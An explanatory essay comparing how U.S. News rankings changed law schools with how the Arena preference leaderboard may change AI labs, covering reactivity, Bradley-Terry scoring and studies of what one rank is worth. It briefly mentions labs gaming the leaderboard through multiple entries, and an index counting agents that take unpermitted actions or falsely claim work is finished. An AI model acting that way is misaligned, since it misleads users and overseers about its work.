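# How public rankings change the priorities of the organizations they rank, from law schools to AI labs

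## Reactivity and the two rankings compared

A public ranking orders organizations, or the things they make, by a published score. Magazines rank universities and hospitals, and websites rank artificial intelligence (AI) models. Publishers intend these lists mostly for outsiders, such as an applicant choosing a school or a company choosing software. But the ranked organizations read them too, and many change what they do to rank higher.

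American law schools are the best-studied case. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began a yearly issue on graduate and professional schools in 1990, and the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder later interviewed the people who run law schools about how the ranking had changed their work. AI labs, the companies that train large AI models, now face a similar ranking. Since 2023, visitors to a website now called Arena (earlier Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) have voted for the better of two answers from different models, and Arena turns the votes into a ranking. Such a ranking is called a preference leaderboard, and Arena's is the largest.

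AI labs may adjust their work to win Arena votes, as law schools adjusted theirs to rise in the U.S. News rankings. Some of the evidence comes from the labs, and the rest is inferred from law schools. That inference is only as strong as the similarity between the two rankings.

### A measure that changes its object

Reactivity is a change in the behaviour of people or organizations caused by measuring, evaluating or observing them. The American psychologist Donald Campbell described the problem in 1957 as a danger to experiments. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a film reduces prejudice, so she gives the audience the same questionnaire about their prejudices before and after the film. The first questionnaire may itself set people thinking and cause some of the change she records. Campbell called such a measure reactive and treated the effect as contamination. A careful experimenter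 adds a group that sees the film without the first questionnaire, and compares the two groups' answers afterwards.

Espeland and Sauder applied the term to public rankings in a 2007 article, *Rankings and Reactivity*. They studied the reaction that Campbell had wanted to remove. Unlike most experimental subjects, a dean knows how the score works, knows that other deans know it, and controls a budget. The article explains the reaction through two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, reactions to a ranking make its judgements come true. Commensuration turns different qualities into amounts on one common scale.

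Reactivity overlaps with Goodhart's law, the better-known idea that a measure loses its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The law generalizes an observation the British economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975 while writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control.

Goodhart's law predicts that a measure will become less reliable once it is a target, and reactivity explains how that happens. For example, a law school's ranking depends partly on its new students' average score on the LSAT, the law school admission test. Espeland and Sauder, in *Rating the Rankings* (2009), reported that many law schools had put more scholarship money into students with high scores and less into students with financial need. Goodhart's law alone would only give a reader reason to trust the average score less as a sign of a good school.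 An account of reactivity must also establish who moved the money, which students lost it, and why the dean thought there was no alternative. Anyone who wants to reduce the harm needs those details, because they show where a different rule or decision could have stopped it.

Reactivity can also occur without the loss of accuracy that Goodhart's law predicts. Suppose a school slips a few places, strong applicants go elsewhere, and a year later the school has weaker students. The ranking has become more accurate because people believed it. Some reactions are also improvements. U.S. News and its supporters argue, as Espeland and Sauder recount, that comparative figures help a school find its weaknesses and give it a reason to work on them. Evidence that an organization reacts to its rank is therefore not enough to show harm.

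### The U.S. News ranking and the 2007 study

When Espeland and Sauder did their interviews, U.S. News ranked all of the roughly 190 accredited law schools in the United States, and no other law school ranking was as influential. But business schools had about half a dozen prominent rankings.

The magazine computed each school's score as a weighted sum of four components (it has changed the formula since):

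$$\text{score} = 0.40\,\text{reputation} + 0.25\,\text{selectivity} + 0.20\,\text{job placement} + 0.15\,\text{faculty resources}$$

Academics rated the schools' reputations in one survey, and lawyers and judges rated them in another. Selectivity was based mainly on the test scores and grades of entering students. The weights work as exchange rates. With all four components on the same scale, one point of reputation is worth two points of job placement. This is commensuration in its simplest form, and Espeland and Sauder objected that nothing in particular justified the rates.

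Schools could also change some components more easily than others. Reputation had the largest weight, but it depended on the opinions of people at other institutions. A school could change its average LSAT score within one admissions season by admitting different people or by paying them to come. Espeland and Sauder noted that even a difference of one-tenth of a point on a single criterion could change a school's rank or the tier in which U.S. News placed it.

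The 2007 article draws on 136 interviews, which the two sociologists conducted in two waves with people from 70 schools, and on visits to seven schools. The interviews cover well over a third of all accredited schools, which is wide coverage for qualitative work, but they average fewer than two per school. The visits help because a researcher at a single school can compare the dean's account with that of the admissions office.

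Interviews are good evidence about reasons. Figures on scholarships can show that money moved from needy students to high scorers, but not why. A dean who says the ranking forced that decision is giving direct testimony about the reason. Such testimony may overstate the ranking's influence, because an outside magazine is convenient to blame for an unpopular choice. Interviewees probably understate their own manipulation, since people describe a rival's tricks more freely than their own.

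The study's interviews establish that certain reactions happened at schools of many kinds, and how the people involved understood them. They can't show what share of all law schools did a given thing, or how much of a trend the ranking caused. To measure the ranking's effect, a researcher would want a group of similar schools without a rank, like Campbell's group without the first questionnaire, but U.S. News had ranked them all.

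### From a vote to a score

Arena bases its ranking on visitors' choices between two texts. A visitor types a prompt, such as a question, a request for a poem or some broken code, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor picks the answer they prefer and learns only afterwards which model wrote each one, as Arena's *How It Works* describes. Votes cast with the names showing do not count toward the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Some of the anonymous models have codenames because their makers have not released them yet. Arena adds such a model's score to the public list only if the lab releases the model and it meets Arena's conditions.

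In May 2026, Arena began counting a second set of votes. These come from its ordinary one-model conversations, a tenth of which it had begun turning into contests between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two biases in these votes: voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if a model from the same maker had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrects for both in the calculation that follows.

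Nobody on Arena gives a model a mark out of ten. The scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method of 1952 that turns wins and losses between pairs into one number for each competitor. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, write it like this, with $R_A$ and $R_B$ for the underlying quality of models A and B:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

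The fraction is one half when the two qualities are equal and rises toward one as A's advantage grows. Adding the same amount to both qualities doesn't change the fraction, so only the gap between two scores is meaningful, and the zero point is set by convention. Arena has only the votes, so it estimates the qualities by finding the scores that would have made those votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood estimation.

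A worked case shows how large the gaps are. In March 2026, Hays and colleagues reported, the first-placed model on Arena had a 58% win rate against the twentieth. The odds are therefore 0.58 to 0.42, or 1.38 to 1. The formula makes the gap in quality equal to the natural logarithm of the odds, here 0.32. Leaderboards usually print a larger number, on a scale borrowed from chess in which 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one:

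$$\text{gap in points} = 400 \times \log_{10}\frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 56$$

The first-placed and twentieth-placed models are 56 points apart, which means users would be expected to prefer the twentieth-placed model's answer in 42 of 100 contests between them.

Gaps on this scale add up. If B leads C by another 56 points, then A leads C by 112, which corresponds to a win rate of about 66%, even if A and C have never been compared directly. Arena needs this property because each pair of models gets few votes. Hays and colleagues report that the usual number is tens to hundreds per pair, compared with thousands or tens of thousands per model. With only 100 direct votes, a true win rate of 58% could easily be measured as anywhere from 48% to 68%. Pooling all the contests reduces this error considerably.

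Pooling the votes rests on the assumption that each model has one quality, which every voter perceives in the same way apart from chance. A lawyer who wants careful wording and a teenager who wants a joke are counted as if they wanted the same thing. Hays and colleagues adopt this assumption on purpose, to see what can go wrong even when it holds, while other researchers study voters with different tastes. Arena therefore commensurates, as U.S. News did. The editors of U.S. News chose and printed their weights, whereas Arena's relative weights for accuracy, charm and length emerge from millions of votes, and nobody sets them or can look them up. Arena does add terms to its statistical model to adjust for an answer's style, which changes the weights without making them visible.

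### From a score to a rank

Arena's main text ranking of 22 November 2026 drew on 9,241,799 votes and listed 427 models. Two Google models led it, Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. By the formula, a seven-point lead means that users should prefer Carbon to Argon in about 51 of 100 contests.

Arena has ranked models without ties since November 2025. A separate column, the rank spread, shows the best and worst places a model could hold given the margins of error on all the scores. In one version of the table from November 2026, the twentieth model had 1,487 points, plus or minus 4, and a rank spread from 11th to 32nd. The leader was 39 points ahead, which corresponds to a win rate of just under 56% against it. Scores at the top of the table were at least as close together as in March.

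The law school and AI model rankings both put competitors in a strict order even though the differences between them are small, so a modest gain can move a competitor past several others. Because both rankings are relative, a school or model can also improve and still drop.

Arena has meanwhile become a family of rankings. In late November 2026 Arena's menu listed twenty of them:

- four for chat, covering text, web search, images that the user supplies, and documents;
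- two for code, both about building web pages;
- three for making or editing images and three for video;
- eight for agents, meaning models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

The menu itself shifts. A ranking for complete web applications opened in July 2026 and was gone from the list by November.

The agent rankings, which started on 4 June 2026, do not use votes between pairs. Arena assigns each working session to a model at random and then records what happens. In the first version it looked at five things:

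- whether the user marked the task as a success;
- whether praise outnumbered complaints;
- whether the agent carried out corrections;
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command;
- whether it tried to use tools that do not exist.

Random assignment means that no model systematically gets the easier jobs, so differences in outcome can be attributed to the models. Arena has revised these signals several times since, most recently on 18 November. One of the eight, the Alignment Index of October 2026, scores failures directly by counting actions the user did not permit, statements wrongly attributed to the user, and false claims that work is finished. A lab that tuned its models for the text ranking would have a different target from one that tuned them for this index, so a claim about "Arena" is ambiguous unless it specifies the list.

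### What the differences mean for the comparison

U.S. News published the weights in its ranking, and schools submitted many of the figures. A dean could work out which number to raise, and often reported that number too. AI labs have no such formula for Arena's votes. They have to learn what voters like from past votes or by trying several versions of a model on them. Arena helps with both by sharing some user feedback with developers and testing their unreleased models. It also earns money by selling evaluations to labs and other companies. The design of the two rankings suggests that labs will react more in how they train and select models than in how they report figures, but only evidence from labs can confirm this.

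A law school also has only one place in its ranking, whereas a lab can have many. On 22 November 2026, three companies held the top fifteen places in the text ranking, with eight for Anthropic, four for Google and three for Meta. Hays and colleagues base their analysis on labs' ability to hold multiple places. They assume that a lab benefits from its best-placed model rather than its average, so each extra entry gives it another chance of a lucky run of votes. Nothing in the law school interviews corresponds to this, since a dean could not enter the same school twice.

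Labs can also get feedback from Arena faster than law schools could from their rankings. A dean waited a year to find out whether a change had worked. Arena added new models to at least one of its lists on most days of September and October 2026, and a lab testing an unreleased model there doesn't have to wait for the public list. If labs react to their rank, they can try and correct changes many more times than a law school could.

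One reason Arena may affect labs less than U.S. News affected law schools is that it has more competition. U.S. News had a near-monopoly on ranking law schools, and Espeland and Sauder thought that business schools kept more freedom because they had several rankings to choose from. Hays and colleagues describe Arena as the foremost of many arenas, and labs also publish their results on fixed tests. A lab that does badly with Arena's voters can therefore point to another table, which a law school in the 2000s could hardly do.

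## Checking who acts on the ranking and what a place is worth

A ranking puts pressure on an organization only if people whose choices affect the organization act on the ranking. For a law school, those people are mainly applicants, along with employers, donors and university trustees. For an AI lab, they are users, business customers and investors. The first check is whether any of them choose differently because a rank has changed.

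A good school would attract more applicants even if nobody published a ranking, so comparing high-ranked schools with low-ranked ones can't show how much the ranking itself matters. Education researchers have used better comparisons to estimate roughly the effect of one place in the ranking. The evidence on AI labs is thinner and consists largely of people saying that Arena matters.

### What one place brought law schools and colleges

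In *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006), the sociologists Sauder and Lancaster combined U.S. News ranks with official admissions figures for about 174 law schools from 1996 to 2003. The magazine then numbered only the top 50 schools and sorted the rest into three lower tiers. Sauder and Lancaster compared each school with itself in other years, so a lasting advantage such as a famous name could not produce the result. They also adjusted for the school's size and for yearly swings in the demand for legal education.

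Among the numbered schools, a rise of one place went with these average changes:

- about 19 more applications;
- a rise of 0.13 percentage points in the share of applicants who scored 160 or more on the LSAT, which runs from 120 to 180;
- a rise of 0.18 points in the share of admitted students who enrolled;
- a fall of 0.20 points in the share of applicants whom the school accepted.

The change per place is small, but schools often moved several places at once. The University of Wisconsin fell from 23rd to 43rd in the 1997 ranking, and its applications then dropped from 1,915 to 1,536. The average top-tier school lost 9% over the same period, which for Wisconsin would have been about 170 applications. The fall in rank might explain the remaining loss of roughly 210, which is less than the 370 that the average effect implies for twenty places. Wisconsin also lost 170 of its 614 applicants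 with LSAT scores above 160, the group that law schools most wanted.

Schools in the top tier received 177 more applications than they would have in the fourth, other things equal, but Sauder and Lancaster found no significant differences among the second, third and fourth tiers. Applicants seem to have cared much more about whether a school had a numbered place than about which unnumbered tier it was in.

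Comparing a school with itself can't rule out that something else, such as hiring well-known professors, may have raised both its rank and its applications. Sauder and Lancaster, who made this comparison, think most movements in rank were statistical noise, which would make this less of a problem.

People admitted to both of two elite law schools tended to prefer one of them until U.S. News ranked the other slightly higher. The preference then reversed. Their chances of admission can't explain the switch, since they had all been admitted to both schools. But this is only one pair of schools, and better scholarships at the newly preferred school could have had the same effect.

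Undergraduate colleges show a similar pattern. *The Impact of U.S. News & World Report College Rankings* (Monks and Ehrenberg, 1999) compared each year's admissions at 30 selective private institutions with the previous year's rank over eleven years, again comparing each institution with itself. A college that fell one place raised its acceptance rate by 0.4 percentage points to fill its class. After a fall of six places, the share of admitted students who enrolled was one percentage point lower. Average scores on the SAT, the college admission test, also fell.

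Monks and Ehrenberg also found that falling in the ranking cost colleges money. Colleges that fell gave larger grants but did not lower their published tuition, perhaps because a lower price would suggest lower quality. A fall of ten places reduced what students on need-based aid paid in tuition by about 4%. Monks summed up the findings in Education Week (2000): "We do not find huge effects, but we find a consistent story."

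Cornell University, where Ehrenberg worked, offered a small test of these estimates. It rose from 14th to 6th in the autumn of 1998. The estimates implied that Cornell would accept about three percentage points fewer of its applicants, enrol one point more of those it admitted, and see average SAT scores rise by eight points. A senior administrator told Monks and Ehrenberg that the actual changes were at least that large. But the ranking formula included admissions figures, so admissions also affected ranks. The two economists acknowledged that they could not test how much this distorted their results.

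### The displayed rank and the information behind it

U.S. News changed its formula from time to time, and some colleges moved many places without changing much themselves. Bryn Mawr College went from 5th to 23rd in one year. These moves help researchers separate the effect of a college's rank from the effect of its quality.

*Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) estimated the effect of rank alone and found that moving up one place increased a college's applications by about 1%. Sauder and Lancaster's 19 applications per place are also about 1% of Wisconsin's pool before its fall, so two different methods give effects of similar size.

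Luca and Smith then looked at colleges that U.S. News listed alphabetically. The magazine still gave readers the data on quality and explained how it calculated its ranks, so a determined applicant could have roughly estimated each college's rank. Yet differences in rank had no effect on applications to these colleges, although applicants did respond to ranks that the magazine printed.

Even the layout of the page may matter. The printed U.S. News guide put colleges ranked 50th or better on the first page of each list and the others on later pages. Meyer, Hanson and Hickman (2017), in *Perceptions of Institutual Quality*, examined 2,613 yearly records of colleges from 2004 to 2013 and found that applications dropped by 2% to 6% just beyond 50th place. They found no similar drop at ranks where they had no reason to expect one, and the overall quality score printed for each college did not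 drop at 50th place either. The effect was stronger in the earlier years, when more applicants used the printed guide.

Other audiences reacted differently. Sauder and Lancaster cite work by Richard Schmalbeck, who found that a fall in a law school's rank did not lower its score in the next U.S. News reputation survey. The academics and lawyers surveyed apparently knew the schools well enough to disregard one year's result. Public funding may be more responsive. NBER's *Ranking Affects the Financial Resources of Public Colleges* links exposure in the U.S. News rankings to more money for public colleges. Any test of a ranking's influence therefore has to specify whose behaviour changed. Law school applicants' reactions could also alter a school's later rank, because their test scores entered the formula.

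### Evidence on an Arena place

Hays and colleagues write that consumers, investors and technology companies treat arena rankings as credible and economically relevant. They cite a Tom's Guide article about a Claude model taking first place from GPT-4, a Barron's article about the Chinese lab DeepSeek alarming stock investors, and an Alibaba Cloud post announcing its own model's high ranks. The trade site The Decoder also says that Arena's rankings are widely cited and that companies often use them to showcase performance.

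These three items show that journalists report Arena ranks and companies advertise them. Companies presumably expect a benefit from advertising their rank, but they also advertise things that turn out not to affect sales. None of the items measures how many customers a model gained by moving up a place.

Share prices could provide harder evidence of what a place is worth, but only if the effect of rank can be separated from the other effects of a release. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 releases of leading models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It reports that in the days around a release, companies whose shares were most sensitive to AI did better than those whose shares were least sensitive. But a release brings new abilities, new prices and publicity along with any new rank. Investors may react to all of these, and the study was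 not designed to separate them.

Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi attach money directly to a rank. People have bet there on which company's model would lead Arena's text ranking on a given date, so first place is worth money to those traders even if no customer cares about it.

The best account of how people use these rankings is *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026), a small interview study of eight computer science researchers. Sadeghi and colleagues recruited them through the University of Waterloo and by personal referral. Three worked on language processing, two on how people interact with computers, two on systems and privacy, and one in another field. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and included questions about the last time the person had chosen a model.

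Seven of the eight relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. Five chose partly by cost, and several stayed with a model once it was good enough. Three said they used leaderboards to narrow the options before testing models themselves. One called a ranking "a prior to somehow limit my search space".

All eight interviewees preferred rankings based on human votes, like Arena's, to rankings based on fixed tests. That is encouraging for Arena, but the interviewer had shown them both types, and a preference stated when asked doesn't show that they consult such rankings when choosing a model. Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight distrusted leaderboards and used them anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that five of them barely knew of leaderboards and one of those five had never checked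 one.

The clearest outside pressure came from academic reviewers. All three language researchers said reviewers expected them to compare their work with the leading models, while those studying human interaction and systems and privacy reported no such pressure. A high rank may therefore bring a model more attention in some research fields than in others. The study doesn't show how much more. Its participants were students and postdoctoral researchers, and none were interviewed as buyers for a large company.

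### Reasons a place may matter less to AI labs

Sauder and Lancaster argued that rankings are especially valuable as signals where outsiders find quality hard to judge. Legal education fits that description because applicants can't attend several law schools before choosing one. AI models are easier to compare, since a customer can give five of them the same task in an afternoon, often for very little money.

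Many businesses do test models themselves. In a 2024 survey by the data company Scale, 72% of enterprises developing AI systems ran their own evaluations (cited in Zhang 2025, *LMArena*, a report for the investment firm Contrary's research arm). Such companies are probably more careful than the average buyer. But they still have to choose which models to test, and a high rank could get a model chosen. If a company tests only the top three, moving from fourth to third matters more than moving from second to first, much as the page break mattered to colleges.

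Customers also stay with models for reasons unrelated to rank. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) summarizes two studies of business and developer use. One found that most firms gave the vast majority of their work to a single model. The other found that users of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many labs' models, kept choosing models with unpublished weights even when models with published weights were cheaper and performed better. Caoui also reports that OpenAI brought back its older GPT-4o after releasing the more capable GPT-5, because many users preferred the old model's style.

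OpenAI gives us reason to doubt that a lab must lead Arena to succeed. Its ChatGPT is one of the most widely used AI products, yet OpenAI had no model in the top fifteen of Arena's text ranking on 22 November 2026. ChatGPT's popularity may come from earlier success, an established brand and habit, and OpenAI might still be losing customers to labs with better ranks. To check that, we would need to compare ranks and market shares over time, not just on one date.

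The opposite pattern, in which the first-placed model also sold best, would be just as hard to interpret. Arena's votes are blind, and Caoui uses them to estimate what consumers want from a model. If the votes do reflect consumers' tastes, the models they prefer will win both on Arena and in the market, even if no customer looks at the ranking.

### Measuring the value of a place from outside

The college studies suggest a way around this problem. An outsider could find two models with nearly equal scores but different ranks and check whether the higher-ranked one attracted more use. The most promising comparison is between first and second place, because the leader gets the headlines. Close scores at the top are common on fixed tests too: *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found several models in the leading group on 12 of 14 benchmarks, with too little evidence to rank them firmly.

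On Arena, however, the top two models often come from the same lab. The chat application Cherry Studio keeps automated copies of Arena's table. In its *Model Leaderboard* (2025), from June 2025, Google held the first two places and led OpenAI's best model by 53 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 58%. In its *Model Rankings* (2026), from February 2026, two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 1,505 and 1,503 points, and Google's best model had 1,486. Google held the top two places again in November 2026. Comparing such pairs might show whether customers switch between versions of a model, but not whether first place draws customers from rival labs. To test that, a researcher would need cases where two labs' best models had nearly equal scores, perhaps from several years and several of Arena's lists.

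Timing also makes the effect of a place hard to isolate, because a model usually reaches first place soon after its release, when its maker is advertising it and journalists are writing about it. A change in Arena's rules would make a better test, as changes in the U.S. News formula did for Luca and Smith. For instance, when Arena stopped giving tied ranks in November 2025, models that had shared a place received different ones, although the models themselves had not changed.

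For the outcome, the researcher could use OpenRouter's data. According to Sacra's *Developer Routing Eclipses Arena Rankings*, OpenRouter offers more than 400 models and publishes daily rankings tied to how many tokens, or small pieces of text, they process. Let $U$ be a model's average daily use in the weeks before or after the rule change, and suppose the change put model A above model B. The estimated effect of the better place is

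$$\text{effect} = \ln\frac{U_{A,\text{after}}}{U_{A,\text{before}}} - \ln\frac{U_{B,\text{after}}}{U_{B,\text{before}}}$$

Subtracting B's growth removes anything that affected both models equally, such as a general rise in demand. If A's use grew by 12% and B's by 5%, A grew by about 7% relative to B. One pair would prove little, since either lab might have cut its prices that week. The researcher should average over many pairs, leave out those with price changes or new releases, and repeat the calculation for dates on which no ranks changed. If differences of 7% are common on those dates, the result is probably noise. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) uses placebo dates in this way to judge movements in bond prices around model releases.

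OpenRouter's users are developers, who can switch models easily and may pay more attention to technical comparisons than other customers do. Its data can't show how a rank affects people who use a chatbot at home or companies negotiating yearly contracts.

To study those buyers in an experiment, a researcher could show people who choose software for their companies the same table of models, prices and scores. A random half would see it in rank order with the ranks printed, and the other half would see it in alphabetical order without ranks. Each buyer would then name three models to test. If the first group named the top-ranked models more often, the difference would be the effect of displaying the rank, since both groups had the same information about quality. The choices would be hypothetical unless the researcher also recorded which models the companies later bought.

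## Tracing how a ranking enters an organization's decisions

Deans have a reason to care about a ranking when applicants follow it, but that doesn't explain how a rank affects a particular decision, such as whom to admit or which course to drop. Espeland and Sauder's 2007 article describes two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration, and law schools supply evidence for both. For AI labs, most of the steps from rank to decision are inferences, so each one needs an observable sign that it is happening.

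### How a ranking makes itself true

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948 with the example of a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, when U.S. News ranks one of two nearly equal law schools above the other, people treat them differently, and a small or accidental difference can become a real one. The 2007 article describes four ways this can happen: through outside audiences, reputation surveys, university budgets and the schools' own efforts to fit the ranking formula.

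A ranking affects an organization most simply through outside audiences. The admissions studies found that strong applicants prefer higher-ranked schools. Their test scores then raise the school's selectivity in the next ranking. Employers could add to the effect by paying the school's graduates more, but *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?* (Stake and Alexeev, 2015) found no sign of this in starting salaries or employment rates.

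A ranking may also influence reputation surveys, though less obviously. U.S. News asks four people at every law school, including the dean and the most recently tenured professor, to rate law schools from one to five, as Jones (2013) explains in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the U.S. News Academic Reputation Scores*. Respondents may answer "don't know", but someone with only a vague idea of a distant school may remember where the magazine ranked it and rate it accordingly, which would feed the earlier ranking back into the survey.

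Richard Schmalbeck's 1998 study found no such effect, but Stake and Alexeev point out that its data were limited. Schools at the top of the ranking also made few large moves to study. Schmalbeck, a law professor at Duke, told the student newspaper, the Duke Chronicle, for its article *Climbing the Rankings* that exactly 16 schools had occupied the top 16 places.

Stake (2006) used a larger set of schools and the rankings from 1990 to 2004. He compared each school's rank for academic reputation with its overall rank, and checked whether the reputation rank moved towards the overall rank a year later:

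$$\text{reputation}_T - \text{reputation}_{T+1} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(\text{reputation}_T - \text{overall}_T)$$

If $\beta_1$ is zero, academics ignore the overall rank. Stake estimated it at 0.200 for schools in the top 17 of the 1990 ranking and 0.045 for all other schools. Leaving the constant aside, a school with the 10th-best reputation and an overall rank of 20th would slip two places in reputation the next year if $\beta_1$ were 0.200. With the lower estimate, the same ten-place gap would lower a school's reputation rank by less than half a place.

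Part of this pull may be a statistical artefact. Any survey contains some chance error, so a school with an unusually good reputation rank one year will tend to fall back the next, even if the published rankings have no influence. According to Jones, U.S. News doubled the number of people it surveyed at each school in 1995, which should have reduced that error. Stake's estimate also shrank at about that time, from 0.102 for the years before 1997 to 0.028 afterwards, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Stake had predicted a decline for a different reason, expecting reputations to move gradually closer to ranks. But that would shrink the gaps between them, not necessarily the response to a gap of a given size.

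The later studies still support Stake over Schmalbeck. Stake and Alexeev bought the magazine's own data, with reputation scores from 1998 on, and used a method suited to figures that change little from year to year. They found that academics' ratings followed the previous year's overall score. A rise of about 17 points in that score lifted a school's rating by 0.1 the following year, while a rise of only about six points did so over five years. They estimated that a rating of 2.4 instead of 2.3 could move a school up five places. Jones, who followed 172 schools from 1998 to 2013, also concluded that rank tends to influence reputation, especially where a school's rank is consistently better or worse than its reputation.

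The studies differ on which schools are most affected. Stake's first estimates were larger for top schools, whereas Stake and Alexeev found the effect mainly among the 96 schools that had never been in the top 40. They suggest that academics know the leading schools well enough to hold their own opinions. They also warn that their method becomes unreliable with few schools, and the leading group had only 52.

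### How slowly the echo works

Stake calls this the echo effect, and a little algebra shows what it does over time. Suppose reputation $r$ has weight $w$ in the overall score, everything else in the formula is $x$ and stays constant, and each year reputation closes a share $k$ of its distance from the overall score. Then

$$r_{t+1} - x = \bigl[1 - k(1-w)\bigr]\,(r_t - x)$$

The bracket is less than one, so reputation moves towards $x$. With the old formula's weight of 0.40 and Stake's estimate of 0.2 for the top schools, the gap between them shrinks by 12% a year and halves in five to six years. In the long run the survey adds no information of its own, even though it keeps 40% of the weight. Stake and Alexeev prove the general result and note that no factor they studied was a complete echo.

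This changes a dean's incentives. In one of their examples, a school shrinks its entering class for one year, and its median LSAT score rises from 160 to 164. The better rank attracts stronger applicants, so the school can return to its old class size the next year and keep some of the gain. Without an echo, the gain would last only for the year of the smaller class.

### Budgets and resemblance

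A rank can also become true because the people who control money believe it. Most law schools belong to a university, and Espeland and Sauder heard of administrators who took a law school's rank into account when they set its budget. If the higher-ranked school gets more money, it can hire better professors and stay ahead. A university president could also respond to a fall in rank by giving the school more money, which would counter this effect. The interviews do not show which response was more common.

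Schools can also change to fit what the ranking formula measures. One school in the 2007 article was an "access" school, meaning that it traditionally admitted people whom other schools turned away. It was close to the next tier, and a somewhat higher median test score might have moved it up. That gave it a reason to reject the applicants it had existed to serve. Such a school can change simply because its staff expect outsiders to believe the ranking, even if no outsider does.

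Stake found that at a typical law school, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentile of students' LSAT scores shrank by a quarter of a point a year over seven years, as one would expect if schools chose applicants by score and applicants chose schools by rank. He had no unranked schools for comparison, so something else may have contributed. He also expected courses to become more alike, because an unusual requirement could put off some applicants and so lower a school's scores. George Mason University's law school, for example, once required a six-hour course in quantitative methods.

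All four routes tend to keep schools where they are, but a stable order is poor evidence for them, because Harvard and Yale were prominent long before 1990. ABA Journal's *Jockeying for position by law schools predated US News rankings* describes schools competing for students with scholarships by the 1950s, and elite law firms reinforcing the order by hiring from the schools with the best reputations. It also reports that 25 years of rankings changed how schools operated far more than they changed the hierarchy. The order also depends on the formula. Frye and Ryan report that U.S. News later changed its method in ways that moved schools up and down. What schools do is therefore better evidence of reactivity than where they rank, since a school may work hard for its rank and end up where it began.

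### What a common scale does to a decision

Commensuration affects even people who don't particularly trust the ranking, because it changes which facts are easy to use. A dean can describe a school in forty pages or give its rank in one word. A busy trustee will remember the rank but not the circumstances behind it, such as a commitment to train lawyers for rural counties.

A common scale also makes all schools compete with one another. Stake points out that some law schools mainly produce research, some prepare students for corporate practice, and others serve people of ordinary means. Ranking them on one list implies that they all have the same goal. He imagines an atheist who chooses Pepperdine, a consciously religious school, over Indiana University's school in Indianapolis because Pepperdine has just entered the top 100. She may be much less happy there, and she could not have predicted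 that from the list.

Turning scores into ranks then makes trivial differences look large. In the magazine's 2005 scores, any two schools ranked between 39th and 102nd were closer than the schools ranked 1st and 6th. A dean whose school fell from 60th to 75th would have had to explain the fifteen-place drop to alumni, even though very little had changed.

Ranks distort comparisons more when they are added together. In another of Stake's examples, three schools score 10, 2 and 0 on one criterion and 4, 5 and 6 on another. They rank 1, 2 and 3 on the first criterion and 3, 2 and 1 on the second, so each school's ranks total four and all three tie. Adding the scores instead gives 14, 7 and 6, which puts the first school far ahead.

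Priorities that a ranking leaves out become harder to defend in meetings. Teaching quality had no direct place in the U.S. News formula. In 2001 the magazine began publishing a diversity index based on the proportions of minority students, but it kept the index out of the overall score. Espeland and Sauder, in *Rankings and Diversity*, judged that this separation "hugely undercuts its impact". They based that judgment on about 165 interviews and several smaller sources, not on a measured comparison. It suggests that publishing a number changes little unless the number counts towards something people watch.

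### Why schools could not keep the ranking at a distance

Organizations often protect their main work from outside demands, which sociologists call decoupling. For example, a company under pressure to take safety seriously can appoint a safety officer and print a policy while the factory runs as before. In *The Discipline of Rankings*, Sauder and Espeland (2009) asked why law schools had not managed to do this with the U.S. News rankings.

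Part of the answer is that a school could not improve its rank through symbolic changes alone. The score used figures from the school's central activities, such as admissions and job placement, and applicants could read the result without hearing the school's explanation. A dean who refused to compete for rank also put only their own school at a disadvantage. Stake compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly but all end up worse off when everyone does. Any school can rise by recruiting students with high test scores if the others do not. When all of them try, the supply of high scorers stays the same, and a school can rise only if another falls.

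Sauder and Espeland thought that external pressure explained only part of how rankings change schools. They drew on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described how prisons, schools and armies control people by observing them constantly and comparing them with a norm. A prisoner who might be under observation at any moment starts to watch himself. Similarly, an admissions officer who knows the school's median LSAT score hesitates over an applicant below it without an order from the dean. The staff judge their own work by its likely effect on the rank, and after some years this feels like ordinary good practice.

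In Sauder and Espeland's account, three things encouraged this. The yearly result made people anxious. It also attracted them, since an administrator who raised the rank could point to a visible success. Even resistance drew people in, because a dean who wants to refute the ranking has to study it, explain it to alumni and keep talking about it.

An experienced administrator whom Espeland and Sauder call Jean knew several people who lost their jobs when their school's rank dropped. Jean also said that schools now turned down many applicants whose records suggested they would do well. The account of the firings is second-hand, and a dean might have had other reasons. But colleagues who believe that someone was fired because the school's rank dropped will work differently even if they are wrong.

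Not every school felt the pressure equally. The law school evidence points to five conditions that made it stronger or weaker:

- **The number of rankings.** Business schools could quote whichever of their several rankings suited them, and law schools had no such choice.
- **Distance from a boundary.** A school just below the top 50 or the next tier had much more to gain from a small improvement than one in the middle of a tier.
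- **Security of standing.** Duke's dean described Harvard, Yale and Stanford in the Duke Chronicle as "pretty much out of reach", so those three could afford to take risks that others could not.
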